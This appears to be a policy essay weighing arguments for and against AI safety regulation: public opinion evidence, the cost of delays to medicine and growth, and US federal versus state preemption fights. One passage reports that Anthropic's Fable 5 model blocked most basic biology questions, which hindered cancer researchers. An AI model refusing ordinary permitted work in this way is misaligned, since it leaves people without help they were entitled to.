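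AI safety advocates frame the issue with warnings of catastrophe, which critics such as Timnit Gebru say draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim in three experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, the experiments had over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about current problems. The experiments can't rule out that companies hope to distract the public with such warnings, but the warnings don't seem to have that effect.

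Campaigners also question whether such warnings move anyone to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, which have a practical interest in getting the answer right. Their explanation is weaker than their result because it relies partly on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. When 21 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings, they found essentially no effect.

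It may help to introduce the subject of catastrophe gradually. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The message that appealed to both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face break-in, and then turned to future disasters. Without a control group, the firm can't tell how much the order contributed to the message's appeal.

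None of these frames turns the public against regulation. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours oversight, found majority support under every framing, though the level varied widely, from 59 to 78 per cent.

### After the rule takes effect

Opposition often fades once people have lived with a restriction. Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter or leave the city centre from January to July 2006, and traffic in and out fell by about a fifth. In September the city's residents voted to keep the charge, and it became permanent the next year. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and pubs in March 2004, and Geoffrey Fong and his colleagues interviewed smokers before the ban and several months after it.

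| Restriction | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm congestion charge | 36% in autumn 2005 | 53% of valid votes in September 2006, and about 70% by 2011 |
| Smoking ban in workplaces, Irish smokers | 43% | 67% |
| Smoking ban in restaurants, Irish smokers | 45% | 77% |
| Smoking ban in pubs, Irish smokers | 13% | 46% |

The Irish figures are especially good evidence because the smokers stood to lose from the ban and the researchers followed the same people over time. The researchers also interviewed smokers in Britain, which had no such ban yet, and support rose much less there.

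These changes fit Laurin's theory that people come to accept a rule that looks certain. But residents of Stockholm could also see the shorter queues, and Irish smokers could see that the pubs hadn't all closed. Some of them may have changed their minds because they learned that their fears were exaggerated, which is a better reason than the rule's apparent certainty.

Opposition doesn't always fade. Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013, and 57 per cent of voters rejected it in an advisory referendum the next year, although the city kept it. Massachusetts made wearing seat belts compulsory in January 1986. Voters repealed the law that November, after a campaign led by the radio host Jerry Williams, and the state didn't get a lasting belt law until 1994. In the Netherlands, a smoking ban took effect in bars in 2008, and owners of small bars fought it so persistently that the government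 exempted many of them in 2011. The Dutch supreme court struck down the exemption in 2014.

Politicians also drop some restrictions before people can get used to them. Edinburgh abandoned its plan for a congestion charge in 2005 after 74 per cent of voters opposed it. Researchers can't measure how opinion changes after a rule that never took effect, so the well-known examples probably make opposition seem to fade more often than it does.

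The public would learn much less from an audit of an AI developer than it did from a congestion charge, because no one can point to a catastrophe that the audit prevented. If developers found that audits cost them little, they might lose interest in fighting them, as the makers of CFCs lost interest in fighting restrictions once they had substitutes. The costs of a long pause, however, would keep growing for as long as it lasted.

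### Minutes, weeks and years

| Mechanism | How long researchers have shown it to last | Could it sustain a weak argument for years? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Minutes | Only among people the rule affects, and while they think they can still defeat it |
| Solution aversion | Minutes | Perhaps, for as long as the disliked remedy is under discussion |
| Group identity | Minutes in the experiments, though party loyalties can last for decades | Yes, once a claim has become a mark of membership |
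| Repetition | About a month | Yes, if someone keeps repeating the claim |
| Traces of a corrected claim | Minutes to weeks | Probably only with repetition |
| Framing | Days to weeks | Only with new exposure |

Repetition and identity are the most likely reasons an argument lasts for years, because both can sustain themselves. A talk-show host repeats a claim for an audience that enjoys it, and listeners repeat it to friends who share their politics. This account fits the volcano claim well, but it is inferred from short experiments, and no one has run a randomized experiment on the effects of listening to a host like Rush Limbaugh for ten years.

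The same mechanisms can preserve bad arguments for AI restrictions. Someone who has wanted to rein in technology companies for years may find a frightening forecast easier to believe when the remedy is regulation. Repetition can make the false story about a military drone killing its operator more believable, as it did with the volcano claim. A campaigner who stops using the story may also seem disloyal to friends who still tell it.

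Safety advocates can also change opinion quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developers went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. They may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have deferred to a confident speaker in an audience that had chosen to attend. The survey had no control group, and a 20-point change in one sitting, whether up or down, does not prove that people reasoned carefully.

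## Estimates: do restrictions cost lives and growth?

AI's defenders tend to justify it to the public by talking about science and medicine, as the magazine The Argument observed. That promise easily becomes a case against restrictions. The argument is that if AI will cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is letting people die. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) lays out this argument and disputes it. Andreessen's Manifesto takes the argument further and calls it murder. Industry groups make a similar claim about growth, and the best-known version puts the cost of state AI laws to the federal government at $600 billion.

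### From the laboratory to the patient

A restriction on AI delays cures only if four things are true:

- AI speeds up medical discovery.
- The restricted work is what speeds it up.
- Medicine is short of discoveries, and slow clinical trials are not the main obstacle.
- Nobody makes up the lost time later.

These conditions multiply. If each of them were only half true, a sixteenth of the supposed delay would remain.

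*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) makes the best-known case that AI could speed up discovery. Amodei, a former biologist, argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei guesses that AI able to do everything a biologist does would make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, though he admits he could easily be wrong.

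The evidence from drug trials is promising but limited. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of molecules that AI had helped to discover. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent of a very small sample passed the second phase, which tests for signs that a drug works. That rate is roughly average. AI seems to have become good at designing safe molecules, but it was not yet clearly better than other methods at choosing what they should do in the body.

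Later results are mixed. In 2025 researchers reported a 12-week trial of rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine had designed with AI to treat a fatal lung disease. Among the 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people. The same year, Recursion dropped a drug it had identified with its software for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, because longer treatment did not confirm the early signs of benefit. In December 2025 Takeda reported success in two large late-stage trials of a psoriasis drug that chemists had designed using physics simulations and machine learning.

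These drugs came from specialised software. SB 53 covers only very large general-purpose models, so it places no duties on a company that trains a small model to design molecules. A pause limited to frontier models would not apply to such a company either.

However, general-purpose models may matter more. This argument appears in the discussion below *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because a scanner also needs a large supply of liquid helium, among other things that depended on other industries. On this view, AI that can do many kinds of work will save more lives than AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but its range of abilities will also make it more dangerous. If that is right, nobody can pause the dangerous part of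 AI research without also pausing the useful part, and a long pause would delay medical advances that save lives.

At least one safety measure has already hindered research. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026), computer scientist Emma Pierson describes the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic feared that someone might use the model to make a biological weapon, so at first it blocked answers to most basic biology questions. For a time, that made Fable 5 less useful to cancer researchers than weaker models. No law required the block, but a law that punished developers for any biological misuse could encourage more like it.

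### Can better drugs shorten the trials?

Only about 10 per cent of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. Amodei expects AI to raise that figure and to shorten trials to about a year per drug. He argues that much of a trial's length comes from measuring the small benefits of drugs that barely work. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed, because researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for results, however good the drug is.

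Teslo's example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Tests on rats predict unusually well how osteoporosis drugs will work in people, so 84 per cent of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late development, because companies can't afford the trials. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

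Amodei has a partial answer. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that worked twice as well could need only a quarter as many. That would cut the trial's cost substantially, but fractures would not happen any sooner. In a comment at Asimov Press, which published Teslo's article, a reader objects that today's trial system may not be much of a guide to a world with a century's progress in a decade. If so, the promised early cures depend on changes to trials that nobody has yet made.

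A delay in discovering a drug can do harm even when trials are slow. If a drug takes one year to find and eight to test, finding it a year late means approving it a year late. The delay matters less when promising drugs are already waiting for money or patients, because a drug found later may start trials at about the same time. In that case, faster trials would save more lives than faster AI. According to Teslo, Australia lets most early trials start after an ethics committee approves them, and people in the industry say these trials begin about twice as fast as American ones.

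Hospitals could also get more out of the AI they have. Trey Ideker, a cancer researcher, told Fortune (2025) that by 2030 AI could probably match every patient to the best existing treatment, but not design new drugs in real time for tumours that resist all existing ones. He wanted policymakers to connect the new computing power to hospital data. A pause in training frontier models would not prevent this.

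Developers may recover some of the time lost to a pause. Chips would get cheaper and researchers could keep improving their methods during the pause, so models might advance unusually fast afterwards. If models caught up to where they would have been without it before any of the cures arrived, no lives would have been lost to the delay. But a sudden jump is also one of the ways a pause could make AI more dangerous, so supporters who count catching up as a benefit have to count that risk too.

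### Six million lives

If all four conditions held completely and AI prevented 10 per cent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would result in about 6 million additional deaths.

Six million people are 0.07 per cent of the world's population of about 8.2 billion. So if the delay reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points, it would save more lives than it lost, on average. For someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent, a year of safety work would pass that threshold by removing a hundredth of the danger, or 0.1 percentage points.

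The result depends heavily on what one counts. The table varies one assumption at a time. The life expectancies and number of future people are illustrative.

| Assumption | Cost of a one-year delay | Cut in risk that would make up for it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents 10% of deaths | 6 million lives | 0.07 |
| AI prevents all deaths | 60 million lives | 0.73 |
| Count years: each person saved gains 10, each person killed in a catastrophe loses 40 | 60 million years of life | 0.02 |
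| Count 100 billion future people as well | 6 million lives | 0.006 |
| The rule delays nothing | None | None |

Counting years of life lowers the threshold because most people who die of disease are old, while a catastrophe would kill children too. If AI also stopped people from ageing, each person saved would gain many more years. But a catastrophe would take those extra years from everyone else, so the threshold would rise much less than one might expect.

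The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older essay "Astronomical Waste" argues that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs a long delay, mainly because of the people who could live in the future. The Forum essay replies that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so the universe would not stay empty. This reply works only for readers who value such a civilisation about as much as a human one. The essay's other, more persuasive reply is that nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years, and that hardly anyone accepts this kind of reasoning about housing or war.

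The essay accepts that safety can justify a delay. Its author would delay AI by one year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by ten years to cut it by one point. The arithmetic easily supports the first choice. On the second, the essay says that nearly a billion people who might have lived would die during the decade. But at 60 million deaths a year, the total is 600 million, even if AI could save everyone. Cutting the risk by one point would save one per cent of humanity on average, or 82 million people. The ten-year delay would therefore lose more lives than it saved only if AI could prevent more than about 14 per cent of deaths, starting at once.

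Neither side can measure a change of 0.07 points in the risk of extinction. A badly designed pause might raise the risk by moving the work to less careful developers, and lives would then be lost through both the delay and the higher risk. Given this arithmetic, a supporter of a pause has to argue that a year of delay would bring a real gain in safety.

The estimates are much smaller for milder restrictions. Lifland's group expected Amodei's proposed waiting period to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If cures came two months later as a result, a million more people would die, and reducing the risk by 0.012 percentage points would offset those deaths. A requirement to publish a safety plan doesn't delay any training run, so the argument about cures barely applies to it.

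### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom has since written much more favourably about speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people already die every day without it.

In the simplest version of his model, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is *x*, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. Even at a risk of 95 per cent, the average person could expect another 70 years.

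Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. That is still very high, because the only alternative to building it immediately is never building it.

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Call the risk of catastrophe today *p*, the yearly death rate before superintelligence *m* (1/40) and the rate after it *n* (1/1,400), and let *r* be the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. The best delay in years is then ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)] / *r*, or no delay if the formula gives a negative number. These are some of its results:

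| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting gains little while people keep dying, and if it is fast, it is soon done.

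The model overstates the harm of a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. The real number is much lower because most people die in old age. If the risk today is 10 per cent, a year's delay is justified in the model only if it cuts that risk by about 2.2 percentage points. With the real death rate, the required cut is about 0.6 points. That is still well above 0.07, because Bostrom expects superintelligence to prevent almost every death, not just a tenth of them.

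Bostrom also deliberately left out future generations. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this approach is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier taken humanity as a whole into account and found that accepting a risk of a few per cent, far below 97 per cent, could easily be rational.

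Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would never take such a gamble, and that nobody should take it for them without the consent of a solid majority of the world. Bostrom partly addresses this by assuming that people value each extra year less than the one before, which lengthens the delays somewhat, but he doesn't discuss consent. Requiring consent is reasonable for a decision that could kill everyone, but the requirement also applies to a long delay, since people who are dying now have not agreed to wait.

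Bostrom's paper offers little support for opposing most safety restrictions. He recommends moving quickly until the most capable systems exist, then often pausing for some months or a few years before releasing them fully, because researchers will learn most when they can study those systems directly. He also finds that safety tests improve the expected outcome, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Both points support outside testing and the ability to stop, which is roughly what the employees asked for in their letter of July 2026.

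### A patient who would rather wait

Pierson, whom Amodei once mentored, hopes that the next models will disappoint, even though she has more to lose from a delay than most people who write about it. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of cancer, and surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before her essay appeared in June 2026.

She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. Software can generate unlimited chess data by playing against itself, but data about cancer come from slow experiments, and nobody may experiment freely on patients. She also thinks scientists have barely begun to use the AI they already have. She is sure that AI will eventually help, and says she would cheer for more powerful models if curing cancer were all they did. But she objects that they will also change much else, faster than institutions can cope with. As evidence, she points to Fable 5. Days after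 its release, the government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic then shut it down completely.

Pierson's two arguments weaken each other a little. If AI won't cure cancer soon, she gives up less by waiting than the essay's title suggests. She can accept the risk of waiting for herself, but a patient with months to live may reasonably choose differently. Bostrom argues that old or ill people should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy people do, because they have less to lose and may not survive a delay.

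Her example does show that someone can badly want cures and still prefer a slower pace. It is also a counterexample to the suggestion that only people untouched by disease would want to slow down.

### Where the $600 billion comes from

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated how much the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. S&P Global (2025) and others repeated his estimate, which has two parts.

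The smaller part, $39 billion, is a saving on consultants, lawyers and other professional contractors. Wagener starts from a finding that AI makes workers who use it 15 per cent more productive, assumes that preemption would raise its use by 20 per cent, and multiplies the two to get a 3 per cent saving on $1.3 trillion in contracts. He gives no evidence for the 20 per cent. The multiplication is also correct only if he means 20 percentage points. If 40 per cent of workers would have used AI anyway, a rise of 20 per cent adds 8 percentage points, and the saving falls to about $16 billion.

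The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener takes a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will make the American economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035. He labels the larger economy "GDP With Federal Preemption" and uses the economy without any gain from AI as the baseline, so he credits preemption with everything AI is expected to add. For that to be right, state laws would have to eliminate the whole benefit of AI for ten years. If they reduced it by a tenth, preemption would bring in $56 billion, and if they reduced it by a hundredth, less than $6 billion.

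Wagener explains how different state rules could slow AI down. Companies may have to build separate versions of a product, and one state's liability law can deter insurers. These are real costs for some firms, but he doesn't estimate them. He also counts 131 state AI laws passed in 2025 without saying how many conflict, and very few of those laws are about frontier safety.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the gain at up to $269 billion. He had mistakenly made that figure too low. He assumed that AI would add 0.4 points to growth every year, but counted the same $120 billion of extra output each year, although faster growth accumulates. Without this error, his method would have given over $1 trillion in tax revenue. Because the estimate can change this much without new evidence about state laws, it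 does not measure what those laws cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) correctly noted that the $600 billion rests on the group's own assumptions.

Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites estimates for a specific law. They suggest that applying Colorado's AI rules across the country could cost up to $53.7 billion in output by 2030, about 0.15 per cent of the economy. But Colorado's law was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it affected many ordinary businesses. The estimates are little evidence of what a rule for a few frontier developers would cost.

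Supporters of state laws sometimes also make claims about costs without estimating them. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* objects that critics "don't even bother to estimate" the cost of regulation, but it calls that cost relatively modest without giving an estimate of its own.

### Europe's disputed 17 per cent

In 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed its AI Act, Benjamin Mueller estimated that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent body receives money from technology companies. He took his data from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies had helped write for the Commission.

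Three of its researchers, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, replied that he had misused it. They had estimated that the rules could add 17 per cent to the cost of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, if its developer was not already doing any of the required work. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk. If a tenth of all spending on AI went to such systems, even the full 17 per cent would add only 1.7 per cent to the total, and Mueller's €31 billion would shrink to about €3 billion.

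Mueller also warned that a small company could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 per cent of its profit. The €400,000 is close to the study's highest figure for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, plus about €71,000 for a year's upkeep. The setup cost is paid only once, and a company that already had such a system would not pay it again. But for a small firm starting from nothing, the first year could be almost as bad as Mueller said. The researchers' reply is much stronger against his total than against this warning.

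Their numbers were forecasts too, made before anyone had complied with the act. The final 2024 law added duties for general-purpose models, which neither estimate covered.

### Costs that economists have measured

Technology regulation has real costs, and the best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In a peer-reviewed 2021 article, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology firms before and after that date. The number of deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the United States. They studied only the short run, so some investors may have returned later, once they understood the law.

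The GDPR also seems to have helped the largest firms for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent just after the law took effect, and that the market became more concentrated as Google extended its lead over smaller rivals. The number of suppliers that websites used had recovered by the end of the year. These findings give some support to the smaller AI companies' expectation that a slowdown would protect the leaders.

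Rules that apply only to firms above a certain size can discourage growth. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour regulations that begin when a firm has 50 employees. They found that firms just below that size innovated less in response to new opportunities, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5 per cent.

These findings apply better to broad laws than to SB 53. The GDPR covers almost every company that handles Europeans' personal data, while SB 53's heavier duties apply only to the largest developers. If those duties cost $10 million a year, an invented figure that is probably too high, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would pay 2 per cent of its revenue and one with $10 billion would pay 0.1 per cent. Few companies would turn away customers to stay below the threshold and avoid a cost of that size.

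A long pause could cost far more, judging by the forecasts that CCIA collected. If a one-year pause made all the gains that Penn Wharton expects from AI arrive a year late, the United States would lose about $660 billion of output by 2035, based on CCIA's yearly figures. That is 0.2 per cent of everything it would produce in the decade. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add $4.5 trillion a year by 2035, and if those gains grew steadily from zero, the same delay would cost about $4.5 trillion. Both estimates are probably too high for a pause in training alone, because businesses could keep adopting existing models.

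## Policy outcomes: what happened to the restrictions

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to let states keep regulating AI. Seven months later the White House sent a one-sentence memo to a legislative leader in Utah, and the state's bill to regulate frontier developers did not advance after that. President Trump's advisers opposed state rules both times. The timing alone does not show that the memo stopped the Utah bill, so explaining these outcomes requires more than a chronology.

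### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single decisions. They look for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. The examples here concern an imaginary letter that may have stopped a bill from passing.

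| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The bill's sponsor complained about the letter |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | The letter arrived before the bill died |
| Smoking gun | Strongly supported | Still possible | A leader privately gave the letter as his reason |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rivals ruled out | Ruled out | Rare, so researchers usually combine several tests |

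Collier warns that the choice of test depends on what the researcher assumes. Anthropic's letter about SB 1047 comes close to "smoking gun" evidence of influence, because it asked for a specific change and the legislature made it. The influence of a general argument is harder to trace. For example, if officials block a rule without ever mentioning cures, that is only weak "straw in the wind" evidence that the medical argument didn't influence them, since they may have reasons they don't publish.

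### The ten-year moratorium

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the proposed ban on state AI rules was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it. Supporters argued that differing state laws slowed the industry and made it harder to compete with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

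The House passed the ban inside Trump's budget bill before most opponents had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban and would otherwise have voted no.

Conservatives then organised against the ban. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, told Woolf that it would undo a Texas law protecting children, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to Congress that they supported Trump's vision of "American AI dominance", which the ban was supposed to serve, but opposed a ban that stopped states from protecting their citizens.

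Axios (2025) reported another objection, that the ban put popular internet grants at risk. Senate Republicans had tied certain federal subsidies to the ban, so only states that held back on AI rules could receive them.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four of them could remove the ban if every Democrat joined them. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, so Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee could be the fourth. Cruz offered her a five-year ban with exceptions for child safety and for a Tennessee law that protects musicians' voices from imitation. She agreed, then pulled out after Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and others complained to her office. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that critics called the exceptions unreliable because states still could not enforce rules that put an "undue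 or disproportionate burden" on AI.

The vote came after four in the morning. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin therefore makes the idea look more unpopular among senators than it was. Cruz claimed that the five-year version would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept supporting it. If he was right, about half the Senate would have accepted that version the day before.

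Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Governor Newsom and left-wing groups, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who led the effort with Blackburn, wanted a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Both sides appealed to American leadership, so that appeal can't explain who won. Child safety and states' rights are more likely explanations, because they gave Republicans conservative reasons to vote against their own leaders.

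### An order and a framework

CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that Congress had failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing AI laws before Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the order (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that America was in a race with unnamed "adversaries" and that 50 sets of rules were especially hard on start-ups. He also objected that some state laws forced "ideological bias" on AI models, but he did not mention medicine.

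As president, Trump could not repeal state AI laws, but he could put legal and financial pressure on the states that kept them. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

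The threat had not produced a court ruling by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

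On 20 March 2026 Trump's advisers published the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that states should not regulate AI development, because it crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. They appealed to innovation, competitiveness and American "dominance", but did not mention cures or name China. Outside government, the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* welcomed the plan as part of an "AI Cold War" with China.

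The argument about borders is a good reason for a federal safety law, but the White House did not propose one. It wanted national security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for their risks, but it opposed any new AI regulator and did not ask Congress to make developers publish safety plans or report incidents. The framework would have removed state duties on developers and relied on voluntary cooperation to address much of the danger.

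Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) predicted that Congress would find anything like the framework very hard to pass, even with Republicans in control. Congress had not passed it by December.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that offered states more in return for their powers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the terms. States could not regulate the development of AI models for three years but could still regulate how people used the models. In exchange, federal law would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, and violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million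 per violation.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Brad Carson of Public First, who also heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that it would turn a floor into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

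The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, was narrower. It would bar new state requirements for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main contents of SB 53 and the Illinois law, so the bill would still stop other states from copying them.

On 19 November, 16 days after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline that replaced this clause with "floor" preemption, under which stricter state laws survive. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, for example, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline. Companies would still face more than one standard, so floor preemption does little for those that want a single set of rules.

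The election probably helped cause this change. Trahan had needed a Republican partner while Republicans controlled the House, but she would soon need one much less. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the new version. But state lawmakers and safety groups had been pressing her since June, and the bill had already become narrower in July. The timing therefore passes a hoop test, but it does not show how much the election mattered.

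The outline is not a law, and Trump could veto a bill based on it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where none of the three speakers expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. One of them, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA, gave a stronger version of the patchwork complaint. He said some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data they may keep to do it. Companies can't resolve that conflict by obeying the stricter law. These laws don't concern frontier safety, though, and courts can already set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one.

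### Utah and the one-sentence memo

Utah's HB 286 resembled SB 53, with a few additions. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and a former Google sales manager. A House committee approved it without dissent.

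On 12 February 2026, Trump's office for relations with the states called Utah's HB 286 "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration’s AI Agenda" in a memo reproduced as the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The memo contained no argument about growth, cures or China. Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, told KUER (2026), a public radio station, that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when a reporter asked what they were.

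According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the Utah House "circled" the bill on 5 February, which means it set the bill aside without a vote. That was a week before the memo, so the memo can't have caused the first delay. This complicates the conclusion of PYMNTS, a business news site, that the memo "had its intended effect".

Earlier White House pressure might have. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, published in Model Republic, a newsletter critical of the White House, reports that officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous few weeks and urged him to drop the bill. If those conversations began before 5 February, White House pressure as a whole passes the hoop test that the memo alone fails.

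The Better Utah Institute's tracker shows that the bill went back to the House Rules Committee on 3 March, and it died there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but the trackers show that it never left the House. Fiefia later said that he had withdrawn it.

Utah's legislators were open to other AI rules. Cabrera (2026), in *White House blocks Utah AI bill*, reported that bills on deepfakes and on chatbots that imitate relationships were still advancing. White House pressure is therefore the most likely explanation for the fate of HB 286. A statement from Fiefia or a House leader that the bill had the votes until the White House intervened would confirm this.

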